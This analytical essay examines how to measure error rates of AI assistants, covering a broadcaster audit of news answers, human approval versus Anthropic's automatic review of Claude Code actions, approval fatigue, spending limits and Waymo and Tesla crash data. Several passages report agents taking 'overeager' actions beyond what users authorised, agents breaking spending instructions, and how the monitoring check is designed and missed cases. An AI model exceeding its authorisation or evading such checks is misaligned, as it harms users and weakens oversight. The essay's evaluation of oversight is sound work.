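An audit avoids the reporting problem because the auditors choose the cases and grade all of them, including the ones no user would have complained about. The study by the European Broadcasting Union (EBU) and the BBC, for example, graded answers, which nobody reviews before they reach the reader.

In late May and early June 2025, 22 public broadcasters in 18 countries put 30 news questions to the free versions of ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity. The questions were based on ones audiences had asked, such as how many people had died in the Myanmar earthquake. Journalists graded 2,709 answers on accuracy, sourcing, context, whether they separated opinion from fact, and whether the assistant had added its own slant. On each criterion, they rated an answer as having no issues, some issues or significant issues.

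| Assistant | Answers with any significant issue | Answers with a significant sourcing issue |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini | 76% | 72% |
| Copilot | 37% | 15% |
| ChatGPT | 36% | 24% |
| Perplexity | 30% | 15% |
| All four | 45% | 31% |

The first key finding in the press release from EBU (2025) is that 45 per cent of answers had a significant problem of some kind. Only 20 per cent had a significant problem with accuracy, so the 45 per cent is not the share of wrong answers, though it is easy to misread that way. The most common problem was sourcing, which includes giving no source or citing a page that doesn't support the claim. In one answer, Gemini presented a joke from a satirical radio programme as fact and linked to an unrelated newspaper video. The 45 per cent is also an average across products and doesn't describe any one of them well, since it would fall to about 34 per cent without Gemini.

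A reader who asked one news question a day and got a significant accuracy problem 20 per cent of the time would see one about every five days. Few of these errors would harm the reader; a wrong death toll, for example, rarely does. The same rate would be alarming for questions about a bank balance or a dose of medicine, but an error rate for news questions doesn't measure how often assistants get those wrong.

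The 2,709 answers are also not 2,709 independent trials, because each broadcaster asked the same 30 questions. Problems other than sourcing affected 9 per cent of answers about the number of countries hosting the 2026 World Cup and 48 per cent of answers about whether Trump was starting a trade war. A different set of 30 questions could easily have changed the overall result by several percentage points. The researchers told the assistants to use the broadcaster's own material where possible, which few ordinary users do, and this may have made sourcing errors more likely. The broadcasters also have an interest in the result, because they compete with AI assistants for readers.

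Exclusions, by contrast, barely affected the broadcasters' result. They could have graded up to 2,760 answers and lost only 51 to refusals, technical failures and absent graders. If all 51 had been bad, the reported share of bad answers would have risen from 45 to 46 per cent.

The BBC had run a similar test a few months earlier. Between the BBC's own two rounds, the share of answers with a significant issue fell from 51 to 37 per cent. That is fast enough progress that the 2025 figures shouldn't be used to describe the assistants of late 2026. Nobody can tell from the published comparison how much of the drop came from better models, because the second round switched to the free versions and adapted the method.

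Each assistant's result is hard to compare with its benchmark score, because makers usually publish scores for a particular model at a particular setting. The journalists tested a free app, in which the search engine and the choice of sources also affect the answer. The closest comparison is with EverydayBench, where agents also often claimed more than the cited page supported. EverydayBench tested different, much newer products on different tasks, so the similar weakness suggests that unsupported citations are a persistent problem, but it doesn't show that the rate has stayed the same.

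An audit can help estimate an error rate only if it publishes its counts. Downes writes that the consumer group Which? investigated AI search tools in 2025 and found that they often made mistakes and sometimes gave risky advice. Her summary is a fair warning to shoppers, but "often" could mean one answer in three or one in thirty.

### Whether few incidents mean few errors

Makers can reply that incidents are very rare compared with use. People now delegate an enormous number of actions to agents, and Engadget noted in its article on the banks that there had been few stories of financial calamity.

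This is a good argument for large, obvious losses. If one in 1,000 of the assistant's 50 million daily actions cost its owner $300, there would be 50,000 victims every day. Banks, consumer groups and reporters could hardly miss them, so the absence of an outcry is real evidence that the rate is much lower. The argument is much weaker for late fees, subtly wrong answers and losses to strangers, which can be widespread without making headlines. It is also weaker for products that have been on sale for only a few weeks.

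A low incident rate also doesn't show what would happen if people stopped checking. In Anthropic's sample, a person was involved in some way in 73 per cent of tool calls. Suppose those people block 90 per cent of harmful actions, and that supervised and unsupervised actions are equally risky before any checking. The harm that gets through is then 0.27 + 0.73 × 0.1, or about 34 per cent of what the agents would cause alone, so removing all supervision would nearly triple it. If people block only 15 per cent, removing supervision would raise the harm by about 12 per cent. Anyone citing a low incident rate today therefore also has to report how much checking produced it.

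Makers could resolve most of this uncertainty by auditing their own logs. Suppose the maker in the first example, with a billion actions and 500 reports, has outside graders check 30,000 randomly chosen actions. If they find 15 harmful errors, the field rate is probably between 3 and 8 in 10,000, which narrows the hundredfold range to about threefold. If they find none, the rate is probably below 1 in 10,000. At one minute per action and $30 an hour, the audit would cost $15,000. Showing that the rate is as low as 5 in a million would require checking 600,000 actions without finding a harmful error. That would cost about $300,000, which a company whose product has taken a billion actions could still afford.

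The audit would also show what share of harmful errors customers report. If the sample implied 500,000 harmful errors and customers had reported 500, that share would be one in 1,000. The maker could then use complaints as an early warning between audits, as long as it checked now and then that the share hadn't changed.

Privacy makes this harder but not impossible. Anthropic and Perplexity used automatic classifiers so that employees didn't have to read people's messages. Perplexity's classifier agreed with a reference set of 1,000 queries on 81 to 89 per cent of labels, which is accurate enough to find out whether people use an agent more for shopping or for travel, but not to count rare errors. If one action in 1,000 is harmful, and a classifier catches every harmful action but also flags 1 per cent of the harmless ones, about ten of every eleven flagged actions will be harmless. To count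 rare errors, makers would have to ask a random group of users for permission to let people grade their records.

Some errors don't appear in the logs. A log may show that an agent paid a bill but not that the payee was a fraudster, so graders would also need to review refund claims and ask owners follow-up questions. Companies that promise refunds, as American Express has, should have better data than most, because customers who can get their money back have a reason to report errors.

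The most useful disclosure would separate unsupervised actions from approved ones and give, for each kind of action, the number taken, the number audited and the number of harmful errors found. When *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (2026) reviewed Comet, Perplexity had already published a detailed breakdown of how people use the product, which showed that 9 per cent of agentic queries were about shopping for goods. The index found that Comet acted with little supervision once started, and found no safety evaluations specific to the agent, no third-party testing and no benchmark results. The public therefore could not learn how often the agent bought the wrong thing.

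## Comparing the system with the human check it replaces

Usage studies can measure how often a person is involved in an agent's actions, but not how carefully that person reviews them. The strongest current argument for removing approval starts from this difference. Approval prevents only the harm that reviewers catch, so if real reviewers block few dangerous actions and an automatic check blocks many, replacing the reviewers with the check makes the product safer. On this view, it would be unfair to hold the check to the standard of someone who reads every prompt closely, because few people do.

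### Why attention falls as a system improves

*Automation complacency* is the tendency to watch a machine less closely once it has proved dependable. In laboratory experiments in the 1990s, people monitored an automated system while doing other tasks, and they missed more of its failures when it had been consistently reliable. Similarly, people who search images for a target, as airport screeners do, miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare.

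It is partly reasonable for owners to check payments less carefully as the assistant improves. Reading a proposed payment still takes a minute, but it prevents less harm when the assistant makes fewer mistakes. Owners also learn to be careless, because one who approves 200 correct payments without reading them saves more than three hours and loses nothing.

*Approval fatigue* is a slightly different problem, in which the number of prompts wears people down. Asking less often should reduce fatigue, but it won't cure complacency if the assistant is nearly always right. Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* reports that fatigue appeared within weeks of Claude Code's release, and that users paid less attention to each prompt as they saw more of them. In Anthropic's usage data, newer users let Claude Code run without approvals in about 20 per cent of sessions, while users who had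 completed 750 sessions did so in more than 40 per cent.

People may not notice when they stop supervising AI effectively. *Looks Fine to Me* (2026) found that this happened often in a small study of how 12 people use AI in everyday life. Software practitioners interviewed for *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) did recognise some of the causes, saying that how closely they watched an agent depended on how risky the task felt, how far they trusted the agent, and how tired or busy they were.

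Complacency can cancel out an improvement in accuracy. Suppose one in every 100 payments an assistant proposes is bad, and its owner blocks 90 per cent of the bad ones, so that one payment in 1,000 goes wrong. If the assistant becomes ten times as accurate and the owner stops checking, one payment in 1,000 still goes wrong. An owner who had been blocking only 14 per cent of bad payments would get most of the benefit, because those checks were stopping so few of them.

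### Anthropic's case for automatic review

Anthropic has published the most detailed evidence for replacing manual approval with an automatic check, called *auto mode*. It released auto mode as a preview in March 2026, and its *Auto mode for Claude Code* recommended using it in isolated environments, where a mistake can't spread. On 14 August auto mode became the default for new Claude Code sessions on the Pro, Max and Team plans. On 22 October Anthropic announced that it would become the default in most Claude apps on those plans the following week. By 12 November, according to the *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026), interactive Claude Code sessions started in auto mode on every plan, although the configuration for American health-privacy rules still started with manual approval.

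In auto mode, a second AI model reviews an action before it runs. In the March version, described in Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, reading files and editing files within the project needed no review. A fast filter that leaned towards blocking checked everything else, and a slower step reconsidered whatever it flagged. The reviewing model saw the user's messages and the agent's actions but not the agent's explanations, so the agent couldn't persuade it to make a bad decision. When the check blocks an action, Claude usually looks for another way to do the task. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, it goes back to asking the user.

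Anthropic first notes that users approve 97 per cent of permission prompts but reject 39 per cent of the plans that Claude presents. It takes this as a sign that many people click through the prompts without reading them. The approval rate is weak evidence by itself, because a perfect reviewer would approve 99.9 per cent of actions from an agent that goes wrong once in 1,000 actions. People may also reject plans because of taste rather than danger.

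Users' settings are better evidence. In June 2026, about half of the active users of the command-line version had written rules letting some commands run without a prompt, and many of those rules allowed almost anything. A quarter of interactive sessions started with permission checks switched off. Auto mode is an improvement for those sessions because they had no human check for it to replace.

The main evidence is an experiment in which Anthropic, through a research vendor, paid 1,053 professional testers to take part in a coding study in a test environment. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not for what. Partway through each session, the text of one permission prompt changed to a clearly dangerous command, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. The command never ran. Anthropic also tested auto mode on the same commands. It published five of the counts below,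 and the other four are calculated by subtraction.

| | Person blocked | Person approved | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Automatic check blocked | 137 | 800 | 937 |
| Automatic check allowed | 6 | 110 | 116 |
| Total | 143 | 910 | 1,053 |

People blocked 13.6 per cent of the commands and the automated check blocked 89.0 per cent. Requiring both to approve would have blocked 943 commands, or 89.6 per cent, so the people added very little. The other 110 commands got past both.

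People added less than their own catch rate would suggest. If their mistakes had been unrelated to the check's, they would have blocked about 16 of the 116 commands that the check allowed, but they blocked six. The commands that the check allows seem to look harmless to people too, at least when those people are working on someone else's project.

The share of dangerous commands that testers blocked also fell, from about 17 per cent early in the session to about 5 per cent after 50 or more prompts, while the automated check's rate stayed flat. This fits the research on fatigue, but each tester saw only one dangerous command, so the figures compare different people. Some of those who reached 50 prompts may have been clicking through quickly from the start.

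### What the experiment leaves open

A tester loses nothing by approving the deletion of somebody else's test files. Owners might take more care with their own bank accounts, so 13.6 per cent could be too low for them. It could also be too high, because the testers knew they were being evaluated, and most household sessions don't contain a dangerous command, so owners have less reason to stay alert.

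Having something at stake may also help less than hoped. TecnoAndroid's *Studio Anthropic* describes five experiments by Walter Quattrociocchi, Chiara Marcoccia and Valerio Capraro, in which 3,132 people answered hard questions after seeing deliberately wrong AI suggestions. They could always say they didn't know. Accuracy fell to about a third of its level without AI, and rewarding right answers and penalising wrong ones made only a slight difference. Answering questions differs from approving actions, but the result makes it harder to blame the testers' poor performance on their lack of a personal stake. Owners would have to be more than six times as good as the testers to match the check.

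A more serious objection is that owners can have information that an automatic check lacks. Suppose the bill-paying assistant proposes to pay $84 to an electricity company that the household stopped using in June. An owner may notice the mistake immediately, but an automatic check would register only a normal amount going to a familiar payee. The experiment was a good test of whether people pay attention, but it couldn't measure this advantage, because the testers had no more information about the project than the check did and the planted commands were clearly dangerous to anyone who read them.

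The 89 per cent figure is also less certain than the 1,053 trials make it seem. Anthropic's post doesn't give the number of different commands in the study. If there were nine, each shown to 117 testers, a check that always blocked eight and always missed the ninth would have scored 88.9 per cent. The result would then depend almost entirely on which nine commands Anthropic had picked.

Anthropic also has a commercial interest. It designed the study and reported it in a post announcing the new default. In the same post, it promotes auto mode with the claim that business customers who use it contribute about 25 per cent more code changes. Anthropic deserves credit for publishing the counts, because outsiders can use them to see how little the two checks differ in what they miss.

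In Anthropic's March figures, the check missed 17 per cent of 52 real "overeager" actions, in which an agent pursuing the user's goal had gone further than the user authorised. With only 52 cases, the true miss rate could be from about 9 to 30 per cent. An employee had refused each action or somebody had flagged it later, so the sample leaves out any that nobody noticed. The check also blocked 0.4 per cent of 10,000 ordinary actions by Anthropic employees. The August study's miss rate was lower, at 11 per cent, but this doesn't show that the check improved, because the August cases were different and more obvious.

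In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the check correctly identified the danger but wrongly treated the user as having consented. For example, a user asked Claude to "clean up" a proposed code change, and the check treated this as permission to overwrite the project's history. Consumers often give similarly vague instructions. "Sort out my subscriptions" could mean listing them or cancelling half of them, and the person who said it is the best judge of which they meant.

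If one action in 1,000 is dangerous, the March version would block about 400 harmless actions for every 83 dangerous ones. Most users would barely notice these false alarms, because Claude usually finds another route. But other routes can be dangerous too. If an agent made three equally dangerous attempts and the check had an independent 11 per cent chance of missing each, at least one would get through about 30 per cent of the time.

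Anthropic also compared sessions from May and June 2026, before the change of default. Serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly requested occurred in 6.3 per cent of sessions under manual approval and 2.4 per cent of those in auto mode. Harm counted as serious if it was at least as bad as deleting rows from a live database. Auto mode had the lower rate at every level of severity that Anthropic tested. The sessions came from real projects, which answers one objection to the experiment.

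But the percentages are shares of the sessions that Anthropic's safety systems had already flagged, not of all sessions. Suppose those systems flagged one in 1,000 manual sessions and three in 1,000 automatic ones. Serious unrequested harm would have occurred in 63 of every million manual sessions and 72 of every million automatic ones, making manual approval slightly safer. The flagging rates could easily differ, since auto mode lets Claude work for longer and longer sessions contain more actions to flag. Longer sessions also get more work done, so the fairest comparison would be harm per action or per finished task.

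Users also chose their own mode, so the two groups may have been doing work with different risks. Someone who keeps manual approval because they are working on a live database can do far more damage than someone who uses auto mode on a hobby project, whichever check is better. Randomly assigning willing users to a mode would remove this problem. An AI model graded the harm in both groups, and the data came only from accounts that had agreed to its use.

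Outside firms that worked with Anthropic have also tested auto mode, with broadly favourable results. Most of this testing covered deliberate attacks, such as the 720 prompt injection attempts, rather than ordinary mistakes.

### From programmers to everyone else

All these figures come from programming. In its October update, Anthropic announces the change for most Claude apps and notes that the data concern Claude Code specifically.

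The comparison could be more or less favorable to human review in other apps. Anthropic has noted that programmers can usually judge a command they are asked to approve, but that an office worker shouldn't be expected to. If a consumer app shows its users technical commands, they may well catch even fewer problems than the testers did. But many consumer actions need no expertise. Anyone can tell whether an email to their landlord contains something they didn't want to say, which an automated check can't do without more context.

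Consumer actions need their own experiment, and the design of *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026) would be a better starting point than a coding study. Participants supervise an assistant through 18 actions in a simulated day of email, appointments and travel. Some approve each action, some let the assistant decide unless it is unsure, and some write standing rules in advance. A product's maker could run the same comparison with people's own inboxes and harmless planted errors.

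Anthropic doesn't treat the check as a replacement for every reviewer. In March it wrote that switching to auto mode is "arguably a regression" for someone who carefully approves every action, and in August it still recommended that users review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves. A careful owner who blocks 90 per cent of dangerous actions lets through slightly fewer than the automatic check does. If their mistakes are unrelated, the two together let through only about one in 90, which supports Anthropic's advice. The testers added almost nothing to the check because they were inattentive and had no information that it lacked.

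The remaining harm also has to be tolerable. If an agent proposes a non-refundable $30,000 mistake once in 1,000 actions, such a mistake gets past the check about once in 9,000 actions, which is 11 times the illustrative limit of one in 100,000.

### Alternatives to approving every action

Besides approving everything or nothing, an owner can choose from several arrangements that require less attention than approving everything, or that direct attention to where it does more good. Researchers have measured few of these arrangements' effects on harm.

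The 39 per cent rejection rate for plans suggests that people engage with them much more than with single commands. They also see a plan before any money moves, and reading one plan takes less time than reading 30 prompts. But a plan can leave out an important detail, such as the amount of a bill the assistant hasn't opened yet.

People may also adopt the agent's preferences without realising it. *Who's Aligned to Whom?*, a randomised trial by Herdağdelen, Joren and Tamkin, had 50 professional analysts evaluate a policy with an AI agent's help. For each of four choices about the analysis, a coin flip decided which of two defensible options the agent would favour. The analysts chose the agent's option 86 per cent of the time, compared with the 50 per cent expected by chance. When asked to justify their choices, 77 per cent repeated the agent's arguments, and only 15 per cent mentioned the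 agent in any answer.

Both options were reasonable, so the trial doesn't show that analysts would have accepted a bad plan. The agent also had less influence on the final recommendation. According to TecnoAndroid, 54 per cent of analysts recommended extending the policy when the agent favoured it and 36 per cent when it didn't. Still, when a household approves its assistant's holiday plan, the choice of hotel may reflect the assistant's preferences rather than the household's.

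Checking at a few points along the way may work better than a single approval. Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues ran three studies of how people verify an agent's work in *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026), and found that people's idea of a correct result is subjective and can change. For example, someone may not realise they want a quiet hotel until they see a noisy one. In *When Should Users Check?* (2025), 48 participants finished tasks 13.5 per cent faster when they confirmed at intermediate points than when they confirmed only at the end, and 81 per cent preferred confirming at intermediate points. However, these results don't show that participants caught more harmful errors.

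**Limits on money and access.** A limit caps the loss even if nobody is monitoring the agent. It has to cover the total as well as each payment, because 120 payments a year of $100 each still add up to $12,000. It also has to be outside the agent's control, for instance on a prepaid card, because agents sometimes break instructions, including an instruction not to spend more than $100.

When Anthropic confined Claude Code to specified files and network connections, its employees saw 84 per cent fewer permission prompts, because the agent could work freely within those limits. That is evidence of less fatigue. The limits also prevent some kinds of harm whether or not anybody is watching, but they can't stop an agent from ruining a file it is allowed to edit.

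A spending limit caps what users can lose, but it doesn't ensure good value or show them when they are overpaying. In an Anthropic experiment called Project Deal, agents traded real goods for 69 employees, each with a $100 budget, and closed 186 deals, Claw Times reports. Some employees unknowingly had a weaker model as their agent and got worse prices. They rated the fairness of their deals at 4.06 on average, while people with the stronger model rated theirs at 4.05, according to The Decoder. Of 28 people who had used both models in different runs, 11 preferred the run with the weaker one.

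The bill payer could have an undo period, holding each payment for 24 hours and telling its owner what it is about to send. An owner who spots a mistake could cancel with one tap instead of spending half an hour on the phone to the bank. If the owner is on holiday and doesn't respond, the bill still gets paid. *Securing Computer-Use Agents* (2026) recommends similar designs, such as drafts, trial runs and recycle bins, but it offers them as engineering advice and doesn't claim a measured effect on harm.

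A delay is more useful than the chance to watch an agent live. In *Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents* (2025), people supervised agents that operated a web browser. Eight of them described switching between the agent's written plan and the screen, often missing actions because the page changed so quickly. Supervision helped them avoid manipulative pages, mainly because they stopped the agent whenever it did something unexpected. With a day's delay, an owner could stop unexpected actions without watching the agent. But a delay protects only owners who look at the list, and it doesn't suit urgent tasks such as rebooking a cancelled flight.

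If an assistant asks for confirmation only before irreversible actions, and 0.8 per cent of its actions are irreversible, as in Anthropic's usage study, its owner would see eight prompts per 1,000 actions. Household assistants send more emails and make more purchases than programming agents do, so a higher share of their actions is probably irreversible, but owners would still see far fewer prompts than if they had to confirm every action.

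Fewer prompts should reduce fatigue, but users may still miss many dangerous actions. In the tester study, testers blocked only about 17 per cent of dangerous commands even early in their sessions. The system also has to recognise which steps need confirmation, and OpenAI's ChatGPT Agent did so in 91 per cent of cases. If the user then blocks half of the harmful actions it flags, only about 46 per cent of all harmful actions are caught, so an automatic check should still review every action.

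The wording of the prompt probably matters as much as the number of prompts. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analysed 290 reports about agents and users' files and found that weak user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80 of those cases, the user let actions go ahead without prompts. In 31, including some of the same cases, the prompt showed a command without explaining what it would do to the files. In a household product, the prompt "Allow payment?" would have the same flaw. A better prompt would be "Pay City Power $840? Last month you paid $84."

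A maker could test whether its prompts work by occasionally showing a harmless false one to customers who have agreed to this. Airports test their security staff similarly, by projecting images of weapons onto X-rays of real bags. These tests would give customers a reason to keep reading the prompts. The maker would also learn how many bad payments its customers catch, which it needs to know before it can argue that an automatic check would catch more.

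## Learning from the record of self-driving cars

Companies have been trying for more than a decade to make cars that drive without human supervision, and the results are better documented than for any other consumer product. Exposure is easy to measure in miles driven. Since 2021 the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the American road safety regulator, has required companies to report crashes that involve automated driving. Police records of ordinary drivers' crashes provide a human benchmark. Two companies have made the boldest claims from such data. Waymo, a sister company of Google, runs taxis with nobody at the wheel. Tesla has sold a system called Full Self-Driving (FSD) since 2016, but owners still have to watch the road.

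### Where driving differs from household errands

Miles of city driving are much more alike than an assistant's tasks, such as paying a bill and cancelling a subscription. A crash is easy to notice because it damages the car and usually angers another driver, whereas a wrong payment may go unnoticed. No equivalent of NHTSA's crash-reporting order covers wrong payments, and nobody has counted how often households pay the wrong company. Waymo also chooses the streets its cars use, and other drivers rarely try to cause a crash. An assistant has to deal with whatever arrives in the inbox, including messages from people who want to trick it.

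Assistants have some advantages over self-driving cars. Most of their errors cost money instead of injuring someone, and they can postpone a doubtful action, which a car in traffic can't do. The driving record is therefore a poor guide to the error rates assistants will reach. It is more useful for showing which kinds of evidence have held up.

### Waymo's driverless miles

Waymo's main peer-reviewed study is by its own researchers. *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only crash rates by crash type to human benchmarks* (Kusano, Scanlon, Chen and colleagues, 2025) covers 56.7 million miles that Waymo's cars drove without a human driver up to January 2025. The researchers took the crash data from Waymo's compulsory reports to NHTSA and the mileage from the company. For the human benchmark, they combined police crash records with state estimates of miles driven, and kept only the vehicle types, road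 types and locations that matched Waymo's. They also weighted the benchmark towards the parts of each city where Waymo drives most, because crashes are generally more common in dense areas.

Waymo's cars had significantly fewer crashes than human drivers that injured anyone, set off an airbag or caused a suspected serious injury. The study also compared 11 types of crash separately, since a good average can hide one type in which the system does worse than people. It found no such type. The largest reduction was in collisions between vehicles at intersections, where the rate of injury crashes was 96 per cent lower (95 per cent interval 87 to 99).

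Waymo has since extended the comparison to 271.3 million driverless miles, up to June 2026, in Phoenix, the San Francisco Bay Area, Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta. It reports 0.01 crashes with a serious injury or death per million miles, 95 per cent below the benchmark of 0.21. The published figures imply about three such crashes where human drivers would have had about 58. Allowing for chance in so small a number, the reduction is between about 85 and 99 per cent.

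Crashes with any reported injury were 82 per cent rarer, but the reduction varied a good deal by type:

| Injury crashes over 271.3 million miles | Expected from human drivers | Waymo |
|---|---|---|
| Between vehicles at an intersection | 404 | 15 |
| One vehicle runs into the back of another | 169 | 88 |
| Pedestrian | 93 | 7 |
| Single vehicle | 72 | 2 |
| Cyclist | 65 | 9 |
| Motorcycle | 43 | 8 |

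Rear-end crashes now make up nearly half of Waymo's injury crashes. Other drivers seem to cause most of them. Jang (2026), in *Where ADS Crashes Differ*, studied federal reports from all the driverless operators and found that in the more serious rear-end crashes, other vehicles hit the driverless car about eight times as often as it hit them.

The best independent check is *Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026), a preprint from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by American insurers. Companies have had to report contacts that no ordinary driver would mention to the police, such as a car scraping its underside on the way into a car park. The researchers read the descriptions of 736 crashes from 2021 to 2024 and judged that a reasonable person would, or might, have reported only 22 per cent of them.

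By that standard, Waymo's driverless cars had 64 crashes in about 50 million miles, 68 per cent fewer than human drivers in the same areas. According to IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), injury crashes were 81 per cent rarer, very close to Waymo's own figure. Results varied by city. Waymo had 76 per cent fewer police-reportable crashes in Phoenix, 35 per cent fewer in San Francisco, and 4 per cent more in Austin, where the sample was small. The benchmark may explain some of the weak result in San Francisco, because IIHS compared Waymo with drivers across the whole urban area without giving more weight to the busy streets where Waymo drives most.

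IIHS could calculate a crash rate only for Waymo. Companies must report crashes but not miles driven, and other operators of driverless cars published few or no mileage figures.

### Criticisms of the benchmark

Waymo's human benchmark includes drunk drivers, tired drivers and people in old cars. Waymo says it wants to measure how its cars affect the roads as they are. That is the right comparison for a city deciding whether to admit driverless taxis, but a sober person with a new car may want a stricter benchmark. In *Waymo Shares Stunning Safety Update* (2026), an otherwise enthusiastic article, CleanTechnica asks for a comparison with new cars that have modern driver aids.

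The insurer Swiss Re, working with Waymo, compared Waymo's injury claims over 25 million miles with those of human-driven cars. Waymo had 90 per cent fewer claims than cars from model years 2018 to 2021, and 92 per cent fewer than cars of all ages. Limiting the comparison to newer cars therefore barely changed the result, although a 2018 model is no longer very new.

Professional drivers would be another demanding benchmark. Waymo says that no public data allow this comparison across a wide range of crash types. *Initial Indications of Safety of Driverless Automated Driving Systems* (2024) compared driverless cars with human ride-hail drivers in San Francisco, but the comparison was based on data from only about a million Waymo miles.

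A more interesting criticism is that driverless taxis are often empty, so they have no passengers to injure. Jang found that the cars were empty in 52 per cent of driverless crashes. Among the crashes compared, someone was hurt in 28 per cent of the driverless ones and 66 per cent of the human-driven ones. Counting only occupied driverless cars raises the 28 per cent to 44, so empty cars account for about 42 per cent of the gap. This comparison covers how severe crashes are, not how often they happen. Waymo answers that its airbags go off whether or not anyone is inside, and crashes that set off an airbag in any vehicle were also 82 per cent rarer.

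The human figures need an adjustment too. About 32 per cent of injury crashes go unreported to the police, so Waymo raises its injury benchmark. Without the adjustment, the benchmark would fall from 3.77 to about 2.56 injury crashes per million miles, and Waymo's reduction would fall from 82 to 74 per cent. The benchmark for serious injuries isn't adjusted this way, so the 95 per cent figure would stay the same.

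None of these criticisms comes close to reversing the result, but it covers only surface streets, not freeways, in five areas with hardly any snow. Waymo also doesn't publish a separate comparison for deaths, because it has too few miles for a statistically reliable one. That is consistent with the RAND calculation that even a perfect record would need about 275 million miles.

### Tesla's supervised miles

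Tesla's FSD steers, brakes and follows a route while the owner watches. Tesla Mag, a French site that follows the company, reproduces the safety figures Tesla published in October 2026 for the previous 12 months in North America. In these figures, a major collision is one that sets off an airbag or another restraint.

| How the car was driven | Miles per major collision |
|---|---|
| Tesla with FSD, supervised | 6,006,200 |
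| Tesla driven by hand, with active safety features | 2,031,221 |
| Tesla driven by hand, without them (built before 2014) | 845,915 |
| US average, as Tesla estimates it | 660,164 |

Tesla advertises FSD as "9x safer than a human", which is the first row divided by the last. But a Tesla driven by hand already goes 3.1 times as far between major collisions as the average car. FSD wasn't driving those cars, so this part of the advantage presumably comes from automatic braking, newer cars and perhaps more careful owners. The first two rows are a closer comparison, and their ratio is 6,006,200 ÷ 2,031,221, or about 3. Tesla itself calls the comparison within its own fleet the "most direct and statistically valid" one.

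The American average also includes more kinds of crash than Tesla's own figures do. Tesla bases that average on crashes in which at least one vehicle was towed. *New Tesla FSD safety data* (Koopman, 2025), an engineer's critique of an earlier edition of the report, points out that many cars are towed without an airbag going off, and that such a crash counts against the average driver but not against FSD.

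Even the threefold advantage combines miles from different types of road. If owners use FSD more on motorways, where major collisions are rarer per mile, it will look safer than it is. Tesla's *Article 39*, a filing for approval in Europe, compares collision rates on the same type of road. On each type, Teslas with FSD had 40 to 69 per cent fewer major collisions per mile than Teslas driven by hand with active safety features, so they went 1.7 to 3.2 times as far between major collisions. Tesla acknowledges in the filing that the comparison doesn't control for weather, traffic or time of day. Koopman suspects that owners turn FSD on for the easier miles.

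A change in the mix of roads can also make a system look less safe than it is. In a critic's blog post, *Tesla FSD and Robotxis Become Less Safe Than Humans*, Motorhead (2026) argues that FSD is getting worse, since crashes are increasing faster than miles driven. But the post also notes that the share of miles driven off the highway rose from 36 to 42 per cent in a year. That shift alone would lower the average distance between crashes, even if FSD had improved on every type of road.

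In Tesla's favour, its count includes collisions that other drivers caused and any crash within five seconds of FSD being active, even if the owner had taken over. Koopman objects that NHTSA's window is 30 seconds. Tesla reports 1,579 major collisions in 9.48 billion miles, enough that chance has little effect on the rate. A Tesla with FSD and an attentive owner may well be safer than the same car driven by hand, though probably by much less than a factor of nine.

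### Why supervised miles can't show what happens without supervision

All 9.48 billion miles had a person at the wheel whose job was to prevent collisions. Ignoring any crashes that owners cause by taking over,

collision rate without the owner = collision rate with the owner ÷ (1 − share of collisions that the owner prevents).

The published figure for FSD with owners supervising is one major collision about every 6 million miles. If owners prevent half of the major collisions that FSD would otherwise have, FSD alone would have one about every 3 million miles, still far better than the average car. If they prevent 90 per cent, it would have one every 600,000 miles, slightly worse than average, and if they prevent 99 per cent, one every 60,000 miles. The published figure is compatible with all three possibilities, and another 10 billion supervised miles would not help to choose between them.

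Tesla makes the same point for a different purpose in its European filing, arguing that it would be a mistake to judge FSD only by how well it carries out manoeuvres, because the system's safety also depends on the driver's ability to take over. Tesla also says, in the small print on its *Full Self-Driving (Supervised)* page, that the current features "do not make the vehicle autonomous".

Tesla could narrow the range by publishing how often owners had to step in to prevent a crash. It came close to doing so in November 2026, when it began releasing version 15 of FSD with a claim of "25x better handling of safety critical cases". In the release notes, Tesla credits a new vision encoder, the part of the software that interprets camera images, and says it improved the "critical intervention rate" by the same factor. But Tesla hasn't publicly defined a critical intervention or said how often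 one happened before or after the update.

One of Tesla's engineers wrote that version 15 is "25x safer" than version 14, which is a different claim, because most interventions don't prevent a crash. If he meant major collisions, version 15 would have one about every 150 million miles, and showing this would take about 450 million miles without any. Tesla's customers drive that far with FSD in less than three weeks, so the company could soon have the evidence. But it made the claim when the first customers were just starting to receive the update.

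### A few crashes in a few hundred thousand miles

Tesla's robotaxis are more relevant to unsupervised driving, but they have covered far fewer miles. The service opened in Austin in June 2025 with an employee in each car who could intervene. Jacobs (2026), in *Tesla Robotaxis are crashing more often than human drivers, data shows*, counts nine reported crashes in roughly 500,000 miles between July and November, or one per 55,000 miles. Because there were only nine crashes, the 95 per cent interval is wide, from one per 29,000 miles to one per 122,000.

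Jacobs compares this with one police-reported crash per 500,000 miles for American drivers, or one per 200,000 after allowing for unreported crashes. Tesla's crash rate is higher than both even at the favourable end of the interval, so bad luck alone can't explain the difference.

The way people count crashes might explain much of it. The 500,000 figure divides miles by crashes, but most crashes involve more than one vehicle. Waymo gives national totals for 2022 of 5.9 million police-reported crashes involving 10.5 million vehicles, over 3.2 trillion miles of driving. The average vehicle is therefore in a police-reported crash about every 300,000 miles, which is the fair figure to compare with a fleet's crash rate.

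Tesla's reports also include contacts that would never reach the police. Webtekno's *Tesla'nın Robotaksileri İçin İlk İki Ay Pek de İyi Geçmedi* gives a median speed of about one mile an hour across 43 of Tesla's robotaxi reports. If only two of the nine crashes were serious enough for a police report, roughly the 22 per cent that IIHS found elsewhere, the rate would be one per 250,000 miles, with an interval from about one per 70,000 to one per 2 million. The robotaxis could then be several times better or worse than the average driver. The share may be higher than 22 per cent, because NHTSA stopped requiring reports of the most trivial contacts in June 2025, just before these nine crashes.

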